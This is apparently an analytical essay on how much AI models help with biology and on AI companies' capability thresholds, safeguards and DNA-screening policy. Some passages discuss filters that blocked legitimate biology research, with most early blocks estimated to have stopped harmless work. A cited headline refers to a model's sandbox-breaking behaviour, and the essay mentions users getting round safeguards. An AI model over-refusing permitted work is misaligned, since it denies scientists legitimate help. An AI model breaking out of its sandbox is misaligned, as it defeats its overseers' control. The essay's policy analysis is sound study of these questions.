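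| May 2025 | Groups of up to about ten (Anthropic) | Written plans | 25% | 63% |
| Late 2025 | Biologists with doctorates (Anthropic) | Written procedures | – | 1.97 times as high |
| February 2026 | 153 beginners (Hong and colleagues) | Three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| February 2026 | 57 beginners (Zhang and colleagues) | Problems on a computer | About 5% | About 17% |
| 2026 | 33 participants (Anthropic) | Written plans | 37% | 64% |

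No two rows differ only in the model, so the table can't show how fast uplift is growing. The trials since 2025 found clearer effects on written and computer-based work than the two from 2024. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the designs of the 2024 trials were also worse at detecting an effect, and RAND's participants had to deal with refusals.

Benchmarks are easier to compare because each model can take the same test. SecureBio combines several of its benchmarks in a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as an index of general AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, as SecureBio explains. The method estimates an ability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each test, using

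expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where e is about 2.718 and a controls how sharply scores rise with ability. Take three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and set a at 1. On a test with a difficulty of 0, they should score 50%, 73% and 88%, so progress seems to be slowing. On a test with a difficulty of 2, they should score 12%, 27% and 50%, so progress seems to be speeding up. The models improved by equal steps in both cases. Combining tests of different difficulty can therefore reveal a steady rise that a single test would distort.

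The index has risen across successive generations of models, though some newer models score below older ones from the same company. SecureBio attributes these drops to safeguards that make models refuse risky questions, since a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Nobody can yet show that a model with a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, because the only large laboratory trial tested a single generation of models.

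Comparing scores across successive AI models can easily mislead. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on World Class Bio, a set of questions that only a few specialists could answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI later corrected the score from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search while the models in the comparison had not. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and generally weaker model, had scored 68% on the same test in June. More refusals or different test settings are likelier explanations for the gap of about nine points than a loss of biological knowledge.

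Another OpenAI product shows how much refusals can lower a test score. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October to approved laboratories, is the same model as Astra with looser limits on what it will answer. On one of OpenAI's tests of risky biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives roughly 89% for Astra and 86% for Rosalind. Both have the same underlying knowledge, so the 15-point gap came from the safeguards.

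Correcting for refusals this way can mislead, because a model may refuse the hardest questions and look better on the rest. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests, but beat a newer model on the questions they answered. A low raw score may be a good estimate of what the public can get from a model, but it underestimates what the model can give someone who can remove the safeguards or has found a way round them. In Zhang's trial, almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that the safeguards had been a problem.

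All these tests also cover only general chatbots, not specialised models that design DNA. Such models helped researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute produce 16 working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the most unusual one differed by about 7% from anything known in nature.

Together, the results indicate that models' knowledge of biology has risen steadily and that, since 2025, models have substantially helped people doing written work. They don't show how much of that benefit carries over to the laboratory, or whether it is growing there. The most useful next study would repeat Hong's trial with both the mid-2025 models and current ones. Detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would take around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025.

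## How have AI companies' fixed thresholds worked in practice?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Under these policies, a company adds stricter safeguards when its tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold. This requires the company to be able to tell when a model has reached one. In biology, companies often couldn't tell, so they had to decide what to do about models that might have.

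### The original design

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which refer to the strictness of the safeguards rather than the danger of a model. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and covered both the theft of a model and its misuse by customers. In biology, a model called for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use a weapon.

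Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 mostly undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped the policy would persuade outsiders to act, and would also get its own staff to build safeguards in time by making them a condition of releasing a model.

The first policy also included a safety margin. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) records that a year later, before any model had set off the stricter safeguards, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It also admitted that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its methods. It considered the risk minimal because models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly. The company also extended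 the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

By May 2025 the large companies had adopted much the same biology threshold, though the details differed in a list compiled by the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Google DeepMind's was a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and Microsoft's had separate levels for help to experts. The Forum recommended using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. It thought that no single test was likely to show whether a model had crossed the threshold, and that nobody yet knew which combination of tests would.

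The main levels in this section are as follows. OpenAI's definitions date from May 2025 and the others from 2026.

| Level | Who gets help from the model | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and using, a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a new weapon without the rare specialists it would now need |
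| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the AI does all the work | Creating a highly dangerous new threat, or completing all the technical work without a person |
| Google Tracked | People with low to medium resources | Attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm |
| Google Critical | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

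### Acting without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, though it had not established that the model needed them. The company reported in the model's *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the level of help that called for ASL-3.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been reasonable, since insiders are very hard to stop. But changing a standard just before it first applies makes the commitment look weaker.

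OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5 a month later.

Both companies had in effect changed the question from "Has the model crossed the line?" to "Can we show that it hasn't?" This makes sense if missing a real danger is much worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Adding the safeguard has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × M. The company should therefore add it when

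p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a real danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the chance of danger is above about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until the chance passes 50%. A company can therefore easily justify cheap safeguards as a precaution, but it will want stronger evidence before it accepts very expensive ones. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, but it doubts that the same will be true of higher levels.

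### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

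Karnofsky's tripwires left this gap between the easier tests and the limit evaluation. Hong's trial had the same problem, because it tested models from mid-2025 but its results came out in the month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models and safeguards together every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

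Anthropic explained that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report, for example, had concluded that the highest standard of security for AI models was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Its frankness is welcome, but outsiders can rely less on a goal that a company may miss than on a condition it must meet before releasing a model. A later revision made explicit that Anthropic could still pause development even if the policy didn't require it, which leaves the choice to the company.

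### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's biology thresholds in 2026 are CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with developing new ones. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes CB-1 as likely crossed. It adds that the new policy relies less on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk.

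The summary of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic is more cautious in the detailed findings, where it writes that it is hard to be fully confident about CB-1, that the test results suggest the model "may" have crossed the threshold, and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier, weaker models as having crossed it. Anthropic is therefore assuming that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1.

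Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misjudged how reliable its technical claims were, and made mistakes that only experts could catch. No expert who tested it rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic applied the same extra biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5 in June.

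Each of these models has two names because of those safeguards. In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked work in high-risk areas. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those restrictions but was available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic thus chose an option between selling a model to everyone and withholding it, without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2.

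Later releases have followed the same pattern. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 5. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again without declaring that the CB-2 threshold had been crossed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked which result would have changed it. Anthropic's published definition of CB-2 doesn't specify one, because it describes an ability in words, and most of the tests measure something else.

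### A line that moved

Anthropic had also revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people developing new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might provide significant uplift to people developing new weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

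ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. The new wording is more specific, and a tester can compare a model with a specialist more easily than decide what counts as "significant". But it is also narrower, because a tool that cut a specialist's work from a year to three months would help a great deal without replacing the specialist. On a literal reading, the August report might have meant that the models had crossed the old threshold.

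In his commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that it is reasonable to prioritize the danger of AI replacing scarce experts, but he worries about considering only that route. He also expects companies to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Any single change could be sensible, but under Quinn's rule for the self-torturer, the company should say what new information justified it. The company could also publish what the old threshold would have required for the next few models, so outsiders could see whether the revision had changed a decision.

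### Google's earlier line

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels to its policy, below its existing Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post Google updated for the change, says the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google has to develop safeguards when a model reaches the tracked level in biology. These may include monitoring, checks on users and ways to detect attempts to get round the rules. Google then estimates the remaining risk, and an internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before Google releases the model outside the company. A model at the critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and Google recommends a particular standard of protection against theft.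 If a model at that level poses a serious risk that safeguards have not dealt with, Google aims to tell the government.

Google's early warnings are its "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, the company examines it more closely and draws up a response. The tracked level is not quite an early warning of the critical one, because Google defines it by a smaller harm, and a model might help with a severe attack without first having been useful for a lesser one.

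Google can make these alerts more sensitive if models are improving so fast that the safety margin looks too small. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it can reset the alert to keep the margin appropriate. This prevents needless alarms, but repeated resets could lead Google to treat warnings as normal, as the shuttle engineers did.

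Google also counts its own release as adding less risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. That may be correct for one release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

### One missing step

Thresholds such as CB-2 describe the end of a long process, which can tilt a company toward deciding that a model has not crossed them, even when everyone acts in good faith. The company can reach that conclusion by finding only one important step at which the model fails. Concluding that the model has crossed the threshold takes evidence about the whole process, and the company can't ethically ask a team to develop and use a weapon to get it. Even if the model does well on separate steps, someone can always argue that something is missing.

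Suppose the process has eight steps, a company has a separate test for each one, and each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The table compares a threshold that requires success on all eight tests with a warning level that requires success on at least six.

| Steps the model can really do | Chance of passing all eight tests | Chance of passing at least six |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 96% |
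| 7 | 5% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 17% |
| 4 | Less than 0.01% | 4% |

A model that could do every step would fail at least one test 57% of the time, and the company would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. The warning level would miss that model only 4% of the time, but a model that could do only five of the steps would also reach it about one time in six. Errors in real tests are often related (refusals, for example, can lower several scores at once), so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its exact size.

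The companies' actions are the best evidence against this argument. Anthropic added safeguards for Opus 4 without proof, and did so again for Mythos 5 and 5.1 after deciding that they had not reached CB-2. OpenAI also acted without proof. So the tilt affected the official verdicts more than it affected the safeguards.

Anthropic also places the burden of proof differently for its two thresholds. It assumes that a model has reached CB-1 unless the company can show otherwise, but concludes that a model has not reached CB-2 if the company finds important weaknesses in it. The tilt therefore comes less from describing the end of a process than from the rule for doubtful cases, which a company can choose.

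Still, safeguards that a company adds by choice are easier to remove. The CB-2 threshold didn't require the extra biology safeguards on Fable, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from loosening them. The tilt will also matter more at higher levels, where safeguards may be too expensive to add just in case.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research deals with this better, because it applies if the company observes *or expects* a certain acceleration. In a stock-market filing that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. It also admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". If CB-2 included the words "or expect", a steady rise in biological capability could meet that threshold before a model had mastered the last step.

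### Would earlier warnings help?

A company could also set warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on results it can collect. It might measure how much time a model saves, or how often an expert has to correct the model, and say in advance how it will respond to each result.

Some existing measurements could serve as thresholds. In a 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had promised an outside review once this estimate passed ten days, that would have answered part of Mowshowitz's question. The estimate is only the graders' judgement, and no report in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so it would be a poor basis for withdrawing a product, though good enough to justify a closer look.

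Lower warning levels would set off alarms more often, and the harm from false alarms depends on what they trigger. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked a lot of legitimate biology work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August to reduce mistakes, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. If the removed blocks were mistakes, at least about 85% of the early blocks had stopped harmless work.

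Anthropic recorded a further drop of about 40% in biology blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, and an older model answers them instead. Anthropic also lets organisations doing beneficial research apply for access to Mythos. These arrangements make a false alarm less disruptive, but they don't help a scientist who is mistakenly blocked and has no institution to apply through.

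Frequent alarms can also become routine, and this may already have happened with CB-1. Anthropic now gives the label to one model after another. According to the card for Mythos 5.1, the company may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. This saves effort, but a label that applies to every new model no longer shows how much the danger has grown.

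Warning levels would probably work best if each one triggered a new step that required fairly little effort, such as a repeat test or an outside review.

### Safeguards inside, disagreement outside

Thresholds seem to have led companies to build safeguards. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers, and other companies have added similar ones. A company's praise for its own policy is weak evidence, but the dates support the claim. Anthropic published its plans for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in October 2024, including real-time filters, monitoring after the fact and a quick response when users got around the safeguards. It had these in place about seven months later, when they were needed for Claude Opus 4. Without the threshold, staff would have had less reason to start early.

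The safeguards have also been used, as in the five September cases that CBS News reported. But somebody still has to check that the filters a threshold requires are on. In August, The Next Web reported that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its biology filters were switched off.

Companies also sometimes act without any threshold. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and other safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece (*Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision. This makes it hard to know how much of companies' caution comes from thresholds and how much from people who would have been cautious anyway.

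Thresholds have had less effect outside the companies. Anthropic says they mostly failed to create agreement about the risks. The company was unsure whether its own model was dangerous in biology, which made it hard to persuade a government that it was. It also blames a political climate that favours growth and competition over regulation, and it no longer expects governments to act just because AI has crossed a threshold.

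According to Anthropic, the policies helped to inform early rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These rules make it easier to see what a company has promised, but they don't amount to agreement on how much help in biology is too much, or on what everyone must do when a model provides it.

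It's hard to separate the effects of unclear evidence from those of politics. Clear evidence seems to matter, since Mythos Preview's hacking results got the American government's attention, but those results did not lead to an agreed procedure. A more convincing test in biology might also get the government's attention, but officials would still have to decide how to respond.

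## When should rules on AI and biology take effect?

A rule that takes effect early has to rest on weak evidence, but waiting for stronger evidence may mean the rule comes too late to work. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly cheaply but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

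In 2009, five large suppliers of made-to-order DNA agreed on a common way to screen orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, which changes faster than researchers can study it. If a government acts at once, its measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

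Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could reverse quickly and cheaply if those choices proved wrong. By that standard, a rule needs less evidence if it is easy to loosen.

### Counting back from the danger

Safeguards take time to build, which makes the dilemma worse. Suppose that a safeguard takes L months and that the ability of AI models doubles every d months. For the safeguard to be ready on the day models become dangerous, work has to start when their ability is only this fraction of the dangerous level:

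starting point = 2^(−L/d)

If the safeguard takes 24 months and ability doubles every eight months, ability will double three times before the safeguard is ready, so work has to start when ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every four months, it will double six times in that period, and work has to start at one sixty-fourth.

| Lead time | Starting point if ability doubles every 8 months | Starting point if ability doubles every 4 months |
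|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59% | 35% |
| 12 months | 35% | 13% |
| 24 months | 13% | 1.6% |
| 29 months | 8% | 0.7% |

The 29-month lead time comes from a real US policy on DNA synthesis screening. The president ordered the new policy in May 2025, and it will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

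A safeguard can arrive too late if planners misjudge how fast ability grows. If they expect ability to double every eight months, they will start a 24-month safeguard when models are at one eighth of the dangerous level. If ability actually doubles every four months, models will reach the dangerous level after a year and eight times that level by the time the safeguard is ready. If planners instead expect four months and the doubling takes eight, the safeguard will be ready two years early. That wastes money, but it is probably much better than being late.

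Real ability in biology has no scale like this. A model that scores 40% on the virology test isn't half as dangerous as one that would score 80%. SecureBio's index doesn't provide such a scale either, because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten to every model's ability and every test's difficulty would change none of the index's predictions, but abilities of 1 and 2 would become 11 and 12, so one model would no longer look twice as able as the other. Models also improve at different speeds on different kinds of work, and nobody knows where the dangerous level is.

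The chance that an attack succeeds has a true zero, but nobody can measure that chance well enough. In the five-barrier example, the chance reached 36% after eight releases. Twenty-four months earlier it was about one in 7,000, and nobody could have distinguished that from zero in a practical trial.

So the formula can't give a government a date, but it shows how much a shorter lead time helps. Much of the lead time often goes on work that restricts nobody, such as writing standards, testing software and training staff. If a government does 18 of the 24 months of work in advance, only six months remain once the evidence arrives. It can then wait until ability reaches 59% or 35% of the dangerous level, instead of 13% or 1.6%, and decide on much better evidence.

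### Wait, prepare or build

A government can wait for proof, tie actions to triggers, or build now whatever would be useful at any level of risk.

| Policy | Cost if the danger turns out to be small | Delay once the danger is clear | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof | Almost none | The full lead time | There is no rule to undo, but nobody can undo an epidemic |
| Tie actions to triggers | Planning and monitoring | Whatever work is left after preparation | Easy before the trigger, and harder once people have to obey a rule |
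| Build now what is useful anyway | The full cost, minus the everyday benefits | None, if the work is finished | A government can close a programme but not recover what it has spent |

Waiting for proof of danger before regulating could mean waiting for an attack, even though it looks like the least burdensome policy. In biology, proof may never come from a test, because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment. After an attack, a government would still need time to put rules in place, and would probably face strong pressure to overcorrect.

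Triggers suit measures that are expensive or restrict people, such as barring unverified users from a model. These measures impose little burden until the trigger is met, but somebody has to monitor for it, and the government has to prepare the action beforehand.

A laboratory network that spots new diseases early is also useful in a natural outbreak, so the case for building one doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. The case for many other safeguards does. A filter that blocks virology questions, for example, does no good if nobody dangerous is asking them, and it still blocks everyone else's.

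These policies are compatible, and a sensible government would probably choose one for each measure. It could pay for disease surveillance now, write screening standards now but enforce them later, and wait for strong evidence before imposing the harshest restrictions.

### Panjabi's triggers

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a trigger that worked. In 2023 Panjabi learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If the virus had started spreading between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

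Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread from person to person. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so the president did not need to know. Panjabi thinks the trigger protected them from two mistakes, ignoring a real emergency and acting on a false alarm.

Officials dealing with AI have a harder job because AI's help with biology probably has no true threshold like sustained spread between people. Panjabi's team also had hospital records from earlier years as a baseline, and they were already working on the country's influenza pandemic plans.

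Panjabi wrote his article partly in reply to Bill Gates, who had warned that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks. The threshold that worried Gates most was whether AI could design a weapon able to kill millions. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a threshold, but says that "nothing followed" because nobody had decided in advance what should happen. He adds that a design is far from a weapon, because someone has to make the weapon in a laboratory.

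The published evidence doesn't clearly support Gates's claim. Anthropic, for instance, judged with some uncertainty that its Mythos models had not reached its own threshold for help with new weapons. But Panjabi's reply doesn't depend on whether Gates is right, because governments would have had no agreed next step even if everyone accepted that AI had crossed the line.

He proposes three triggers, each with an action.

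| What Panjabi is watching for | What it should set off |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent testing of AI models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for AI systems that design biology |
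| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work needs | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of desktop DNA machines |

These are better than a test score in one respect, because they describe the loss of a barrier in the world outside the company. They also give people other than the developer work to do. But they would be hard to use in their current form.

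It isn't clear whether the first trigger has already been met. Beginners with AI outscored experts on the virology test, but the test had them answer questions rather than rescue a real experiment. Panjabi doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and "substantially" in his third trigger is as vague as "significantly" in the companies' thresholds.

Timing is a bigger problem. Without watermarks or some other way to trace a design, a supplier may not know that AI produced the sequence in an order, so tracing tools have to exist before anyone can reliably notice the second event. Proving the third would probably require a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took months to run and publish. If screening then took another two years to put in place, the safeguard would come very late.

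So it is better to build tracing and screening now. Panjabi seems to want this too, since he complains that a Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January. The triggers could then determine how strictly these safeguards apply.

### Asilomar

Early rules are less worrying if governments loosen them when the danger turns out to be small. Genetic engineering is the best-known test of whether they do.

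In 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, and the scientists could only guess at the risks. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, which banned some experiments and allowed others only in specially equipped laboratories.

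The rules hindered useful research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard was racing to produce human insulin in bacteria, and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed because of contamination. A rival group in California succeeded that year with synthetic DNA, which faced fewer restrictions.

As evidence came in, NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and several more times after that. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. In 1981 two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but NIH kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded.

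NIH could do this because the guidelines were its own, so it could change them without an act of Congress, and it had a standing committee to review them. Scientists who wanted looser rules also had evidence, including experiments that suggested the weakened bacteria in common use were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Congress had considered more than a dozen bills on the subject, and if it had passed one, the rules might have lasted much longer. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own law in 1977, and laboratories there still need a permit for such work.

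Asilomar shows that early rules can be temporary, but its organisers concentrated on accidents and left deliberate misuse off the agenda, which limits the comparison with AI. Researchers can study accidents by experiment, but they can't find out that way how many people would use AI to plan an attack. Years without an attack are only weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary, so officials will find it harder to justify loosening rules on AI than it was to justify loosening the Asilomar rules.

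Asilomar is also famous partly because it went well. The limits on exporting encryption lasted for years after critics had shown their weaknesses. Rules on high-risk biology have also become stricter again. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, but in July 2026 it banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*).

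A review date makes an early rule easier to correct. The new American screening policy calls for a review at least every four years. If companies keep releasing models every four months, a dozen will come out between reviews. NTI wants any future law on screening to require a review of its rules every two years.

### The rules in late 2026

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening since 2002 as a progression of reactive steps. The latest step came on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued its new screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order.

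The delay left suppliers unsure what to prepare for. The previous policy, from 2024, had stages planned for April 2025 and October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But from May 2025 suppliers knew that the government intended to revise or replace it. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the stricter standard was due in eleven days and that the promised guidance had still not appeared. Five weeks later the White House replaced the whole policy.

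Under the new policy, anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research must buy any synthetic DNA, and any machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and report suspicious orders. NIST will also test whether the screening works, whereas the 2024 policy relied on suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

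The policy does not cover research without federal funding, which by one estimate accounts for 25% of American work on human pathogens. A later administration could also easily correct the policy, as Collingridge would have wanted, or abandon it.

A law could cover all gene synthesis suppliers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require them to screen their orders and customers. The bill would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

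Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the two bills quickly and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the rules would not be ready until 2028, about 26 years after scientists built the first virus from made-to-order DNA.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, are more hopeful. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018, compared with 18 since 2022, and they think one of Kingdon's policy windows has opened. Their count includes letters, reports and bills that never became law, so it is a better measure of attention to screening than of protection. But they are right that support is unusually broad. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, security experts and former White House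 officials, called for compulsory screening. Later that month Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House about a warning from researchers and AI executives that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode".

AI companies can easily support these rules, since DNA suppliers would do most of the work. But large American suppliers have also endorsed a law for the whole market, which would make their careless competitors screen too.

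A proposed European Union law would make screening compulsory for every supplier that sells in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. American rules could also affect foreign suppliers, who would have to follow them to sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

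Nearly all of this concerns DNA suppliers. For AI models, the main new national measure in the United States is the White House accord, which the president and the heads of several large AI companies signed in the autumn of 2026. It covers biosecurity and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. But it contains no trigger in the sense used here, because it is voluntary and, as Panjabi points out, companies largely decide for themselves what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act.

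### Preparations that don't need a threshold

In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is giving the lab £100 million. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

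OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, but in computing, model credits, access and technical help, according to the government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The companies presumably value these at their own prices, so the contribution may cost them much less than £200 million. The lab will also depend on firms whose products are part of the reason for creating it. Reid (2026) notes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the government also gave more money to its AI Security Institute, which tests new models. That seems wise, because someone independent of the companies still has to judge their models.

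The lab is an example of a measure that is useful at any level of risk, because faster vaccines will save lives even if AI never helps anyone start an epidemic. But the lab will take time to produce results, and it does nothing to prevent an attack.

RAND (2026) proposes a wider strategy with nine layers of protection, aimed at events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Steph Guerra, who led the work, argues that an attacker might get round any single layer, but the nine together would make every stage harder.

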